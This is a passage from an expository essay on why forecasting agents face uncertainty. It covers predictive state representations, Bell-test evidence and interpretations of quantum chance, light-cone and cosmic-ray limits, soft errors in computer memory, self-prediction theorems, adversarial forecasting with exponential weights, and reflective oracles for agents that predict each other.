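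If two states give the same probabilities to all future observations whatever the agent does, the agent can't tell them apart from any history, but it doesn't need to in order to make forecasts. *Predictive state representations* (PSRs) go further and leave out hidden states altogether. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) describes a PSR's state as the probabilities of hypothetical futures, called *tests*.

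A test is a sequence of future actions and observations, such as "push, see the door open". Its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. An agent that knows the predictions for all possible tests knows everything about the state, according to *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013). In many systems, it can calculate all the predictions from a few of them, called a *core set*.

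For Hibbard's two-state program, the agent can calculate all its forecasts from a single number. The probability of seeing 0 after doing a is 0.2 in s0 and 1 in s1, so if the agent gives s1 probability p, its forecast for seeing 0 after doing a is q = 0.2 + 0.8p. The agent can calculate its other forecasts directly from q, without first working out p. For example, its forecast for seeing 1 after doing b is 0.375 + 0.125q.

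If the agent does b and sees 1, it can update q as follows:

new q = (0.435 − 0.175q) / (0.375 + 0.125q)

This is equation 2.1 again. The numerator is the prediction for doing b, seeing 1, doing a and seeing 0, and the denominator is the prediction for the first half of that test. The agent starts with q = 0.2. After it does b and sees 1, q becomes 1, and after it does the same again, q becomes 0.52. Calculating with the hidden states s0 and s1 gave the same two forecasts, but this calculation uses neither state.

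A practical advantage of PSRs is that they use only observable quantities, whereas an agent with a belief state typically has to know the set of hidden states, which is a strong assumption (*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In a PSR, two histories lead to the same state if they give the same predictions for the core tests. For example, Hibbard's program makes the same predictions after (a, 1, a, 0) as it does at the start, so an agent can treat these histories as equivalent.

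A PSR can also be at least as compact as a POMDP. The *dimension* of a system is the smallest number of predictions from which the agent can calculate every other prediction as a weighted sum. Hibbard's program has dimension 2 because constants such as 0.375 require a second prediction, for example 1 − q for seeing 1 after doing a. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) proves that the dimension of a POMDP never exceeds its number of hidden states.

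The same paper shows that the forecast for the next observation is enough to determine the whole belief state if the matrix of observation probabilities has full rank, meaning that no state's observation probabilities are a weighted sum of the other states' probabilities. Listening for the tiger meets this condition, so a forecast of 0.745 for "left" is possible only if the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. If listening were right only half the time, the forecast would be 0.5 whatever the agent believed.

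However, not every PSR has a matching finite POMDP. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, prove that a POMDP with k hidden states can't model a system of dimension greater than k. They add that some systems of finite dimension have no adequate finite POMDP, even though a finite list of predictions is enough to model them.

### Is the hidden state real?

PSRs raise the question of whether a hidden state is a fact about the world or only a device of the model. Under the doubling map, the hidden state is a number with infinitely many digits. Yet after every history, the predicted probability of any particular string of n readings is 1/2^n. The system therefore has dimension 1, and its predictive state never changes. The forecasts would be exactly the same for independent tosses of a fair coin, so an agent with only the one-digit sensor could never tell whether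 its readings came from a deterministic law or from chance.

Hibbard describes a similar problem for his finite programs. A shorter program may give every history the same probability as the program that generates the agent's observations. Hibbard's agent picks the most probable program and gives shorter programs more weight, so it would then never pick the true one, however long it observes. Its mistake about the hidden states would not affect its forecasts.

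A hidden state can be a real part of the environment as well as a device for organising forecasts. The tiger is behind one of the doors whether or not the agent's model has a state for it, and the agent can find out which by opening a door. Similarly, with a sensor that showed two digits of x, the agent could soon distinguish the doubling map from a pair of independent coins, because the second digit of each reading would always be the first digit of the next.

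It therefore seems best to ask whether a hidden state affects a stated set of possible observations. If it does, the agent can test claims about the state like any other claim about the world. Otherwise, the agent can't tell from its evidence whether the state is real, and its forecasts will be the same either way.

Hibbard's argument doesn't require an answer to this question, because his premise about the agent's partial view needs only the possibility that two environments that have given the agent the same history so far will respond differently to its next action. An agent that can't rule out either environment should assign some probability to each response, using either a belief state or a list of predictions. It should make the same forecast if quantum chance causes the difference.

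## Quantum chance, cosmic rays and the limits of what an agent can foresee

Hibbard's first premise is that the universe is quantum mechanical at its deepest level and therefore fundamentally uncertain. Unpredictable measurements alone don't establish this, because a deterministic law such as the doubling map can also produce readings that look like coin flips. Physicists have stronger evidence, but it still doesn't prove that the world is random, and it better supports the claim that some quantum measurements have results no agent can foresee.

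### The Born rule and Bell's theorem

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a *state*, from which physicists calculate the probabilities of measurement results. The simplest system is a *qubit*, which gives one of two results, 0 or 1. Its state consists of two numbers, c0 and c1, called amplitudes. Under the *Born rule*, the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude's size, |c0|² for 0 and |c1|² for 1 (*Quantum Coin Flipping, Qubit Measurement and Generalized Fibonacci Numbers*, 2021). If the two amplitudes are equal in size, each result has probability 1/2 and the qubit behaves like a fair coin.

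The rule also applies to pairs of particles. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, describe pairs of photons with an amplitude of 0.383 for both being horizontally polarised and 0.924 for both being vertically polarised. Squaring these amplitudes gives probabilities of about 0.15 and 0.85. The photons in such a pair are *entangled*, meaning neither has a quantum state of its own.

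The Born rule doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that hidden instructions carried by each photon cannot reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Such instructions would fix each photon's result in advance, just as a lock fixes the result of the robot's push, and the probabilities would reflect only our ignorance of the instructions.

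Experimenters usually test a version of Bell's theorem due to Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt (CHSH). Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, explain it with two boxes, A and B, which are too far apart to exchange signals during a trial. In each trial, each box receives a random input, 0 or 1, and produces an output, +1 or −1. Let E(a, b) be the average product of the two outputs when A's input is a and B's input is b. The CHSH quantity is

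S = E(0, 0) + E(0, 1) + E(1, 0) − E(1, 1)

Suppose hidden instructions fix A's output as x0 for input 0 and x1 for input 1, and B's output as y0 or y1 in the same way. For any one set of instructions, the expression for S becomes

x0(y0 + y1) + x1(y0 − y1)

If y0 and y1 are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average over many trials cannot be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts that suitable measurements on entangled particles can give S = 2√2, or about 2.83.

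Even if each box picks its instructions at random, S cannot exceed 2, because it is still an average of 2s and −2s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) likewise explains that the CHSH bound doesn't assume that outcomes are determined. An experiment that finds S above 2 therefore counts against local randomness as much as local determinism, and cannot by itself show that the world is random.

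### Tests without loopholes

For decades, every Bell test had at least one of two weaknesses. Either the boxes were close enough for a signal to pass between them during a trial, or the detectors missed so many particles that the recorded trials might not have been typical. Hensen, Bernien and colleagues removed both in 2015, using electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. They ran 245 trials over 220 hours and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. A local model would produce a violation at least that large with probability 0.039, so the evidence was fairly weak. A second run gave 2.35 ± 0.18, and Hensen, Kalb and colleagues (2016), in *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond*, report a combined value of 2.38 ± 0.14.

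Much stronger evidence comes from Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023), in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*. They placed two superconducting qubits at opposite ends of a 30-metre pipe cooled to within a twentieth of a degree of absolute zero. Light takes about 100 nanoseconds to travel that far, and each measurement finished before a light signal about the other side's random input could arrive. They also counted every trial, so they did not have to assume that the recorded trials were typical.

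In more than a million trials, Storz and colleagues found S = 2.0747 ± 0.0033. This is closer to 2 than the value from the diamonds, because the entanglement was imperfect, but it exceeds 2 by more than 22 times its margin of error. The value from the first diamond experiment exceeds 2 by about twice its margin of error. Storz and colleagues calculate that a local model would have a probability below 10^−108 of producing a result like theirs.

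### Three ways to keep determinism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that Bell's theorem rules out hidden variables altogether, because a working theory with hidden variables already existed when Bell wrote. The proof assumes that influences are local, that each measurement has a single outcome, and that the choice of measurement is independent of the particles' hidden state. A determinist can accept the experimental results by giving up any one of these assumptions.

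*Bohmian mechanics* gives up locality, so the setting of one piece of apparatus can immediately affect the result at a distant one. In this theory, which Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952, particles have definite positions at all times and the quantum state guides their motion deterministically. However, the particles' exact starting positions are unknown, and the theory assumes that they are distributed according to the Born rule.

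It might seem that an agent in a Bohmian world could predict every result by measuring these positions more precisely. The Bell tests give a reason why it couldn't, provided that nobody can send messages faster than light:

1. Suppose that a hidden state fixes both outputs in every trial, and that it is independent of the inputs.
2. In trials where neither output depends on the *distant* input, S averages at most 2, as shown above. In other trials, it can reach 4 at most.
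3. An overall value of 2.0747 therefore requires at least 3.7% of trials in which an output depends on the distant input.
4. An agent who knew the hidden state could recognise these trials, choose its own input accordingly, and learn the distant input from its own box's output before light could bring the news.

If such messages are impossible, agents cannot know the hidden state in every trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bell's Theorem* draws the stronger conclusion that agents in a Bohmian world who cannot send such messages also cannot predict results with more certainty than the quantum probabilities allow. It adds that this "absolute randomness" is compatible with deterministic physics.

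Bohmian mechanics therefore treats quantum uncertainty as uncertainty about a hidden state. If it is true, Hibbard's premise about physics is a special case of his premise about the agent's partial view. The uncertainty is still aleatoric for the agent, because no observation it could make would remove it.

Kavuri and colleagues used this kind of unpredictability to build a public source of random numbers. They measured entangled photons at two stations about 110 metres apart and published 512 random bits after each successful attempt. Over the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded. Each attempt needed at least 820 bits of *min-entropy*, meaning that nobody could guess the raw results with better than a 1 in 2^820 chance. Reaching this threshold took 10.8 seconds on average, or about 2.7 million trials. The raw results are highly biased, so the procedure guarantees only about one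 unpredictable bit for every 3,300 trials.

In *many-worlds* theories, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. The state of the whole world changes deterministically, and after an observer measures a qubit, that state contains one branch in which the observer saw 0 and another in which the observer saw 1. An agent could know all this before the measurement and still be unable to predict a single next observation, because its history continues with 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. A model that predicted 0 would be wrong in the branch where the agent saw 1.

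In the many-worlds view, the Born rule gives each branch a weight. Philosophers dispute why an agent should treat these weights as probabilities when every outcome occurs. The view therefore gives clearer support for the claim that a deterministic model fails than for the claim that probabilities should replace it.

*Superdeterminism* gives up the independence of the measurement choices. Baas and Le Bihan (2020), in *What does the world look like according to superdeterminism?*, describe it as the view that a local and deterministic account of the Bell tests is possible if one rejects this assumption. Something in the past would then have influenced both the particles and the random inputs, in just the way needed to produce S above 2. (A related proposal, retrocausality, lets the later choice of measurement affect the particles' earlier state.)

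No Bell test can check that its inputs are independent without assuming it. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (2024) acknowledges an apparent circularity in using Bell tests to produce randomness, since the tests already need random inputs. Such experiments can produce more randomness than they use, and *randomness amplification* can start from an imperfect source, but both need some randomness to start with. Kavuri and colleagues also list the independence of the inputs among their assumptions.

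The main objection to superdeterminism is that it would undermine far more than Bell tests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Shimony, Horne and Clauser imagined a conspiracy in which the maker of the apparatus and the physicists' assistants follow the same secret list of inputs and outputs. Such a conspiracy could produce any correlations, including ones that quantum mechanics forbids. Without claiming that it was impossible, the three physicists objected that the same suspicion could apply to any experiment with random choices, such as a drug trial. They also argued that science couldn't proceed if researchers took the suspicion seriously without evidence of a specific causal link.

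The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly complains in *On tardigrades, superdeterminism, and the struggle for sanity* that superdeterminism requires initial conditions so finely tuned that they interfere with our brains or our random number generators. Its defenders reply that quantum mechanics lacks a physical description of measurement, which they hope a superdeterministic theory would supply. The burden of proof lies with them until they have a detailed theory that makes successful new predictions.

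If superdeterminism were true, the argument about faster-than-light messages would no longer apply, because that argument depends on the hidden state being independent of the inputs. Bell tests would then not guarantee that quantum results are unpredictable, and an agent that discovered the hidden variables might be able to forecast those results. The agent's choice of measurement would also carry information about the particle's hidden state, much as the expert's choice of box carried information about the prize.

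Hibbard's premise is therefore safer if it claims only that agents cannot foresee some quantum results. That claim holds on the standard account, in Bohmian mechanics and, in the sense just described, in many-worlds theories. Whether the world itself is random depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the experiments don't settle.

### Coin flips and billiard balls

An unpredictable photon may make no difference to a robot at a door. But Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that every successful practical use of probability, including for coin flips, originates in quantum chance.

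They start with colliding balls. In quantum mechanics, a ball cannot have both an exact position and an exact momentum, so it is uncertain how far off-centre it will strike the next ball. Each collision multiplies this uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, where r is the ball's radius and l is the average distance between collisions. For billiard balls with a radius of 2.9 centimetres that travel a metre between collisions, the factor is about 70. The initial uncertainty is 5.1 × 10^−17 metres, but after eight collisions it is as large as a ball, and quantum mechanics no longer determines which ball is hit next. For bumper cars, this takes about 25 collisions. For molecules of air or water, the uncertainty is that large by about the first collision.

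By the same formula, quantum chance is rarely the first limit on prediction, because an agent reaches that limit only if it knows everything else almost perfectly. A player who knows the point of impact to a tenth of a millimetre will lose track of the balls by the second collision. Knowing it to a nanometre would extend the forecast to about four collisions.

Albrecht and Phillips trace the randomness of a coin toss to the nerves of the person tossing it, whose signals vary in timing by about a millisecond. They attribute this variation to molecules jostling in water, and hence to quantum chance. With their figures for the toss, the variation changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to make heads and tails equally likely.

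Albrecht and Phillips's figures are hard to accept. They assume a coin one centimetre wide that leaves the hand at 10 metres per second. It would rise about five metres and, by their formula, spin more than 600 times per second. At 40 spins per second, which is closer to an ordinary toss, the same variation in timing would change the number of spins by only about 0.03. They concede that they have probably neglected significant factors, and offer the estimate only as a plausibility argument. Other sources of variation, such as the force of the flip, might still make the outcome depend on quantum chance, but the calculation doesn't show this.

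Albrecht and Phillips also discuss a possible counterexample from the physicist Sean Carroll, who suggested betting on the millionth digit of π. The digit is a mathematical fact, so no quantum process affects it, yet odds of one in ten seem fair to someone who hasn't calculated it. They reply that the randomness comes from the person choosing which digit to bet on, because that choice depends on quantum events in the brain.

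This reply may explain why a long series of such bets is fair, but an agent that faces a single bet on a stated digit still needs a forecast. Albrecht and Phillips discuss only probabilities that describe randomness in physical systems, and exclude those that express a person's confidence in a theory. An agent's forecasts combine both kinds. Even if quantum events in a caretaker's brain once determined which doors to lock, the lock is now in a definite position, and the robot's forecast of 0.8 reflects its ignorance of that position.

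### What the past light cone leaves out

Relativity limits prediction even if the laws of physics are deterministic. Nothing travels faster than light, so an agent can have evidence only about events in its *past light cone*, the events from which light has had time to reach it. We see the moon as it was 1.3 seconds ago and the sun as it was about eight minutes ago.

Suppose an agent wants to predict what its sensors will show one second from now. Anything within one light-second, or about 300,000 kilometres, could affect the reading. The agent has no direct evidence of what is happening there now, so it must infer this from earlier conditions. To be certain of the reading, it would need to know the conditions s seconds ago everywhere within s + 1 light-seconds. But signals from that time have reached it only from within s light-seconds. Whatever the value of s, the agent lacks data about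 a shell one light-second thick. A flash of light from that shell could reach its sensors at the moment it is trying to predict, and no warning could arrive before the flash.

The physicist Robert Geroch and the philosopher John Earman used arguments like this to distinguish determinism from predictability. The laws may fix the future from the complete present state of the world, but no agent has access to that state. The argument depends on the shape of the universe, because there would be no missing shell if space curved back on itself and light had had time to reach the agent from everywhere.

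An agent cannot be certain of its forecasts because of the light-cone limit, but this does not mean that surprises are likely. A robot that has found a door unlocked can almost always ignore whatever might be approaching from beyond the moon. It should put the probability that the door will open slightly below 1, but the difference may be far too small to affect its choice.

### Are cosmic rays unpredictable?

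Hibbard's own example of an unpredictable observation is the arrival of cosmic rays, which are fast particles, mostly protons, from other stars. The light-cone limit does not explain why they are unpredictable, because protons travel more slowly than light. A proton with an energy of 10 GeV (ten billion electronvolts) is about 0.4% slower. If the proton and a flash of light left a star 100 light-years away at the same time and travelled in a straight line, the flash would arrive about five months earlier.

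An agent could therefore receive advance notice of the proton in principle, although something unseen might still deflect it on the way. This would be hard to arrange in practice, because to give one second's warning, a detector would have to spot the proton 75 million kilometres away, about half the distance to the sun, and report it by a light signal. A gamma ray would better illustrate the light-cone limit, since it is a form of light and no signal can overtake it.

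Magnetic fields are a greater obstacle. A proton has an electric charge, so a magnetic field bends its path. In the weak fields between the stars, a 10 GeV proton spirals with a radius comparable to the distance from the earth to the sun. Irregularities in the fields keep changing its direction, and it may wander for millions of years before it arrives. By then its direction is almost unrelated to where it came from. To predict its arrival, an agent would need to know the proton's starting point and the fields along its whole route, and nobody has these data. Most of the uncertainty in Hibbard's example therefore comes from hidden state.

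Quantum chance also affects what happens after the proton reaches the atmosphere. The proton collides with an atomic nucleus and starts a shower of other particles, some of which decay into *muons*, short-lived relatives of the electron. A muon at rest lasts 2.2 microseconds on average, and quantum mechanics gives only a probability that a particular muon will reach the ground.

The *rate* at which muons arrive is much easier to predict. At sea level, about one muon per minute passes through each square centimetre of a horizontal surface. A detector of 100 square centimetres therefore records about 100 per minute, or 1.67 per second. If the arrivals are independent, they follow a *Poisson distribution*, in which the probability of no arrivals is e^−m when the average number is m. The probability of at least one muon in a given second is

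1 − e^−1.67 ≈ 0.81

A deterministic model that always predicted a hit would be wrong in about 19% of seconds. But over an hour, the expected number of muons is 6,000, with a standard deviation of about 77, or 1.3%. An agent could do well with a single number if it needs only a rough hourly total, but it needs a probability to predict the next second. The amount of uncertainty therefore depends on what the agent is trying to predict as well as on the physics.

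### When a particle flips a bit

Cosmic rays can also disturb the computer an agent runs on. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge or as the state of a few transistors. Cosmic-ray showers include neutrons, and a neutron may strike the nucleus of an atom in the chip and break it apart. The fragments knock electrons loose, and part of the circuit collects some of the resulting charge. If it collects enough, the bit flips. Engineers call this a *soft error* because it leaves the chip undamaged and disappears when the computer next writes to that location.

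On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost altitude and made an emergency landing in Tampa. Several passengers were hurt. According to Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025), Airbus concluded from the incident that strong radiation from the sun could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. In November, Airbus told airlines to change the software on many A320-family aircraft before their next routine flights. The order covered more than 6,000 aircraft, about half the fleet, according to CNews' *Airbus : 6.000 A320 doivent changer d'urgence un logiciel vulnérable* (2025).

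Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, a Greek news report, traced the malfunction to the computer that turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Thales, which makes the computer, replied that the computer met Airbus's specifications and that Thales was not responsible for the software in question. About two-thirds of the affected aircraft needed an earlier version of the software reinstalled, which took around two hours.

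The evidence that radiation caused this incident is limited. The explanation came from Airbus, and the US aviation regulator had opened an investigation but had not commented when Dawn published its report. A soft error also leaves no damage to inspect, so investigators may have to infer it by excluding other causes. The software seems to have mattered as well as the radiation, since the remedy was an earlier version, which would not stop particles from striking the chip but might handle corrupted data better.

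A soft error can change an agent's record of its own past. If a flipped bit turns "closed" into "open" in the delivery robot's memory, the robot will calculate ρ(o | ha) from a history h that never happened. Computers can reduce this risk with error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair any single flipped bit in a block and usually detect two. This protection can still fail when several bits flip in the same block, and an error may also occur in the processor while the robot is calculating its forecast.

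## Environments that contain the agent and other predictors

The delivery robot's memory is a physical part of the building, which is why a particle can flip a bit in it. To forecast the building completely, the robot would therefore have to forecast itself, including the forecast it is about to make. This can limit prediction even if the physical laws are deterministic and the sensors are perfect. Prediction is harder still if something else in the building is predicting the robot.

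### A part cannot record the whole

Suppose the robot's memory has k bits and the rest of the building has m bits. The whole building can be in 2^(k+m) states, but the memory can be in only 2^k. With k = 3 and m = 2, the building has 32 states and the memory has 8, so each memory state has to stand for four building states on average. A larger memory doesn't help, because the building that contains it grows by the same number of bits.

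Thomas Breuer proved a more general result in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995). No observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it, whether the system is classical or quantum and whether its laws are deterministic or random. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) gives the central step, that an observer cannot tell two states of the whole system apart if its own state is the same in both, because anything it has recorded is part of its own state.

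The theorem applies only if at least two such states exist. If the laws tied every bit outside the robot's memory to a bit inside it, most of the 32 combinations would be impossible and the memory could track the building perfectly.

Breuer's theorem is also about the present, so it doesn't show that any forecast must be uncertain. The robot can't record the position of every speck of dust, but the dust doesn't affect whether the door will open. The theorem doesn't rule out an agent knowing its own program either. A standard technique called *quining* gives a program access to its own source code, which may be much smaller than the memory the program uses.

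David Wolpert proves in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* that nobody can build a computer that processes information faster than the universe does. So an agent that tried to predict events by simulating everything, including itself, could not always finish before they happened.

### Questions about one's own answer

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) represents a predictor as two functions on the set U of possible histories of the universe. For each history u, X(u) is the predictor's setup, including the question it faces, and Y(u) is its yes-or-no answer. Wolpert calls this pair an *inference device*. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history with that setup.

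No device can infer everything, because it cannot infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a setup in which it says "yes" exactly when its answer is "no", which is impossible. Wolpert names this theorem after Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows every force and position in nature and so finds nothing uncertain. Even if the universe is deterministic, no intellect inside it could reliably predict all of it.

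A second theorem concerns two devices that predict each other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice is about to answer "yes", and ask Alice whether Bob is about to answer "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right, however clever they are. The theorem assumes that any setup of one device can occur together with any setup of the other, so neither controls what the other is asked.

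These results hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and even for devices with unlimited computing power. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, attributes them to the devices being part of the universe they make inferences about. The definition of inference is also broad, since it counts right answers that a device gives by accident.

However, Wolpert's first theorem establishes only one unanswerable question per device, tailored to that device. A different device might answer it, and the robot might still predict every door in the building. The theorems also rule out only guaranteed correctness. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) presents a less contrived limit in a toy theory of physics, where agents are themselves systems within the theory and cannot know certain measurement outcomes simultaneously.

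### Forecasts that make themselves false

An environment can turn Wolpert's awkward question into a permanent problem by reacting to the agent's forecasts. Imagine a lamp whose controller has access to the forecast before each step:

1. The agent uses a deterministic rule f, which turns its history h into a forecast f(h), either 1 for "on" or 0 for "off".
2. The controller reads f(h), or calculates it from a copy of the agent's program and the same history.
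3. The controller sets the lamp to 1 − f(h), so the forecast is wrong.
4. At the next step the history is longer, but the controller does the same again.

The agent is therefore wrong every time, whatever rule it uses. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*, after Georg Cantor's method of constructing a sequence that differs from every sequence on a list.

Nothing in this environment is random, and the agent may be able to see all of it. An outsider with a copy of f could predict the lamp perfectly using the deterministic model 1 − f(h). The agent could know that this model is correct but could not use it to make its forecast, because the forecast would have to equal its own opposite.

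An agent that tosses a fair coin and predicts "on" for heads and "off" for tails will be wrong half the time on average if the controller can't see the toss. Over 10,000 steps, it will make 5,000 errors on average, compared with 10,000 for any deterministic rule.

The agent could instead announce a probability, without tossing a coin. But a controller that reads the announcement can switch the lamp off whenever the announced probability of "on" is at least 0.5, and on otherwise. If the agent keeps announcing 0.5, the lamp stays off and the forecast is inaccurate, but announcing a lower probability would switch the lamp on.

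Even so, forecasting 0.5 limits the agent's loss. If the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, the agent loses 0.25 per step, whereas it would lose 1 by forecasting 0 or 1. No forecast can guarantee a loss below 0.25, because at least one of the outcomes, "on" or "off", is always at least 0.5 away from it.

### A guarantee for randomised forecasts

Most environments are not this hostile, and an agent that predicts only by tossing coins will miss any pattern they have. The standard *exponential weights* algorithm lets the agent exploit patterns without losing its protection. The agent starts with N forecasting rules, such as "always on" or "same as last time", and gives each a weight of 1. At every step it picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to the rule's weight, and makes that rule's forecast. After seeing the outcome, it multiplies the weight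 of every rule that was wrong by e^−η, where η is a small positive number.

The agent's *regret* is the number of errors it makes minus the number made by the best single rule in hindsight. After T steps, its expected regret is at most

√(T ln N / 2)

if η is √(8 ln N / T). The proof follows the total weight W of all the rules:

1. W starts at N. It ends no lower than the weight of the best rule, e^(−ηL*), where L* is the number of errors that rule has made.
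2. Suppose that at some step the agent has probability p of picking a rule that turns out to be wrong. The wrong rules then hold a share p of the weight, so the step multiplies W by 1 − p + pe^−η. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that this factor is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8).
3. The sum of p over all the steps is L, the agent's expected number of errors. Therefore e^(−ηL*) ≤ Ne^(−ηL + η²T/8), which rearranges to L − L* ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8. The chosen value of η makes these two terms equal, and they add up to the bound.

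With 10 rules and 10,000 steps, the bound is about 107, so if the best rule makes 2,000 errors, the agent should expect at most about 2,107. This holds even if the environment is not random and its designer knows the algorithm, the current weights and all the agent's earlier choices.

But the environment must choose each outcome without seeing the random draw for that step. A controller that sees the draw can make the agent wrong all 10,000 times. If the rules include "always on" and "always off", one of them makes at most 5,000 errors, so the agent's regret is at least 5,000.

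Neither the coin nor the bound shows that an agent needs a stochastic *model*. The weights in the algorithm measure past success, and the agent can use them without assigning probabilities to observations. The controller can also defeat an agent that has a stochastic model if the agent always predicts the observation its model makes most probable, because its output is then a deterministic function of its history.

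An agent that may announce numbers between 0 and 1 doesn't need random output either. Under the squared penalty, it can announce the weighted average of its rules' forecasts, and its total loss will exceed the best rule's by no more than the same bound. The bound holds even if the controller reads the announcement. The diagonal argument therefore implies that an agent needs to randomise only if it must commit to a single outcome and would otherwise do so predictably.

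### Agents that other agents predict

An agent must commit to a single action each time it acts. In his eighth chapter, Hibbard uses the game of *matching pennies* to consider agents whose competitors predict their actions. Two players each place a penny heads up or tails up. One player wins if the pennies match, and the other wins if they don't.

Deterministic agents that play a long series of these games compete for computing power, because an agent with enough resources to learn an accurate model of its opponent can always win. Hibbard ran simulations in which each agent predicted its opponent from a lookup table. The tables started at the same length, and each grew when its agent won and shrank when its agent lost. Over a wide range of settings, one agent eventually gained all the resources and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the series stable, and an agent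 that picks heads or tails with equal probability wins half its games on average.

Hibbard also describes Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's environment, which can alter the agent's memory. In it, any deterministic agent that seeks rewards receives a reward of 0, while an agent that picks at random from n actions has an expected reward of 1/n.

An agent whose opponent always predicts it correctly might detect this from its own forecasts, because an accurate ρ will give probability 0 to winning whether the agent chooses heads or tails. This forecast is deterministic, and it is correct as long as the agent chooses predictably. The agent needs a less predictable way of choosing, and a stochastic environment model would not give it one.

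Hibbard therefore adds a special action that means "choose at random". The agent records which of its actions were random and learns from experience the value of choosing randomly, separately from the values of heads and tails. It has to keep them separate because deliberately playing heads always loses, while playing heads on the toss of a hidden coin wins half the time. The environment receives the action but not the record of how the agent chose it.

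For this to work, the agent needs a source of random values that other agents can't access. Hibbard calls the agent's situation "hopeless" if it has nothing private. He also considers Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a nearly infallible predictor, irrelevant to designing agents for our universe. That judgment seems hasty, because his own simulations concern opponents that can become almost infallible at predicting any deterministic agent with fewer resources.

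### Reflective oracles

In the cases so far, only one side could predict the other. If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, each simulates a simulation of itself and neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how such programs could reason about each other consistently.

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions, possibly including ones no computer can answer. Fallenstein and colleagues define an oracle that answers questions about programs, which may themselves consult the oracle. The query O(M, p) means "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle must answer 1 (yes) if the probability is above p and 0 (no) if it is below. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, and it draws each answer independently. An oracle that meets these conditions is called *reflective*.

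A program M can query the oracle about whether M itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then output the opposite of the answer, so M = 1 − O(M, 0.5).

- If the oracle always answers 1, M always outputs 0. The probability of a 1 is then 0, so the oracle should have answered 0.
- If the oracle always answers 0, M always outputs 1. The probability of a 1 is then 1, so the oracle should have answered 1.
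- If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. Any value of 1 − q above or below 0.5 would require a definite answer, which leads back to one of the contradictions above. The only consistent value is q = 0.5.

M is a version of the lamp controller, and the oracle handles it by answering at random. M can't be built to always contradict the oracle's answer, because each query produces a new random draw.

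Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for all questions about programs that are certain to finish with an output of 0 or 1. They then use it to build agents that choose the action with the higher expected value and treat other agents as an ordinary part of the environment. In matching pennies, if the player who wants a mismatch were more likely to play heads, the other player would certainly play heads. The first player would then certainly play tails, contradicting the assumption. The same reasoning rules out a bias towards tails, so both players must choose each side with probability 0.5. This is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents using a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium.

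*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must learn about both their opponents and the game they are playing. An agent can learn to predict its opponents if its initial beliefs give some probability to the strategies they use. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct such a class, which includes every computable strategy. They prove that agents in an unknown computable game can converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if they repeatedly draw a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and act as if it were true.

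Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*. An ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to such an oracle's answer probabilities, although nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are.

Wyeth and Hutter apply this work to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that weighs up every program consistent with its observations. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and is not part of it. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so no environment in its model can contain an agent like itself. A version with a reflective oracle avoids this mismatch. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent approach, but acknowledge as a serious limitation that it still assumes unlimited computation. (They leave aside more radical alternatives such as infra-Bayesian physicalism, which replaces a single probability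 distribution with a set of them.)

Reflective oracles support stochastic models better than the coin-tossing forecaster does, because with a reflective oracle the correct forecast of M's output is 0.5 and no definite forecast is consistent. But this assumes that the oracle must answer every such question and that it can randomize its answers in a way no program can predict. A real computer can also avoid the contradiction by running out of time and giving no answer.

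### Deterministic sequences that look random

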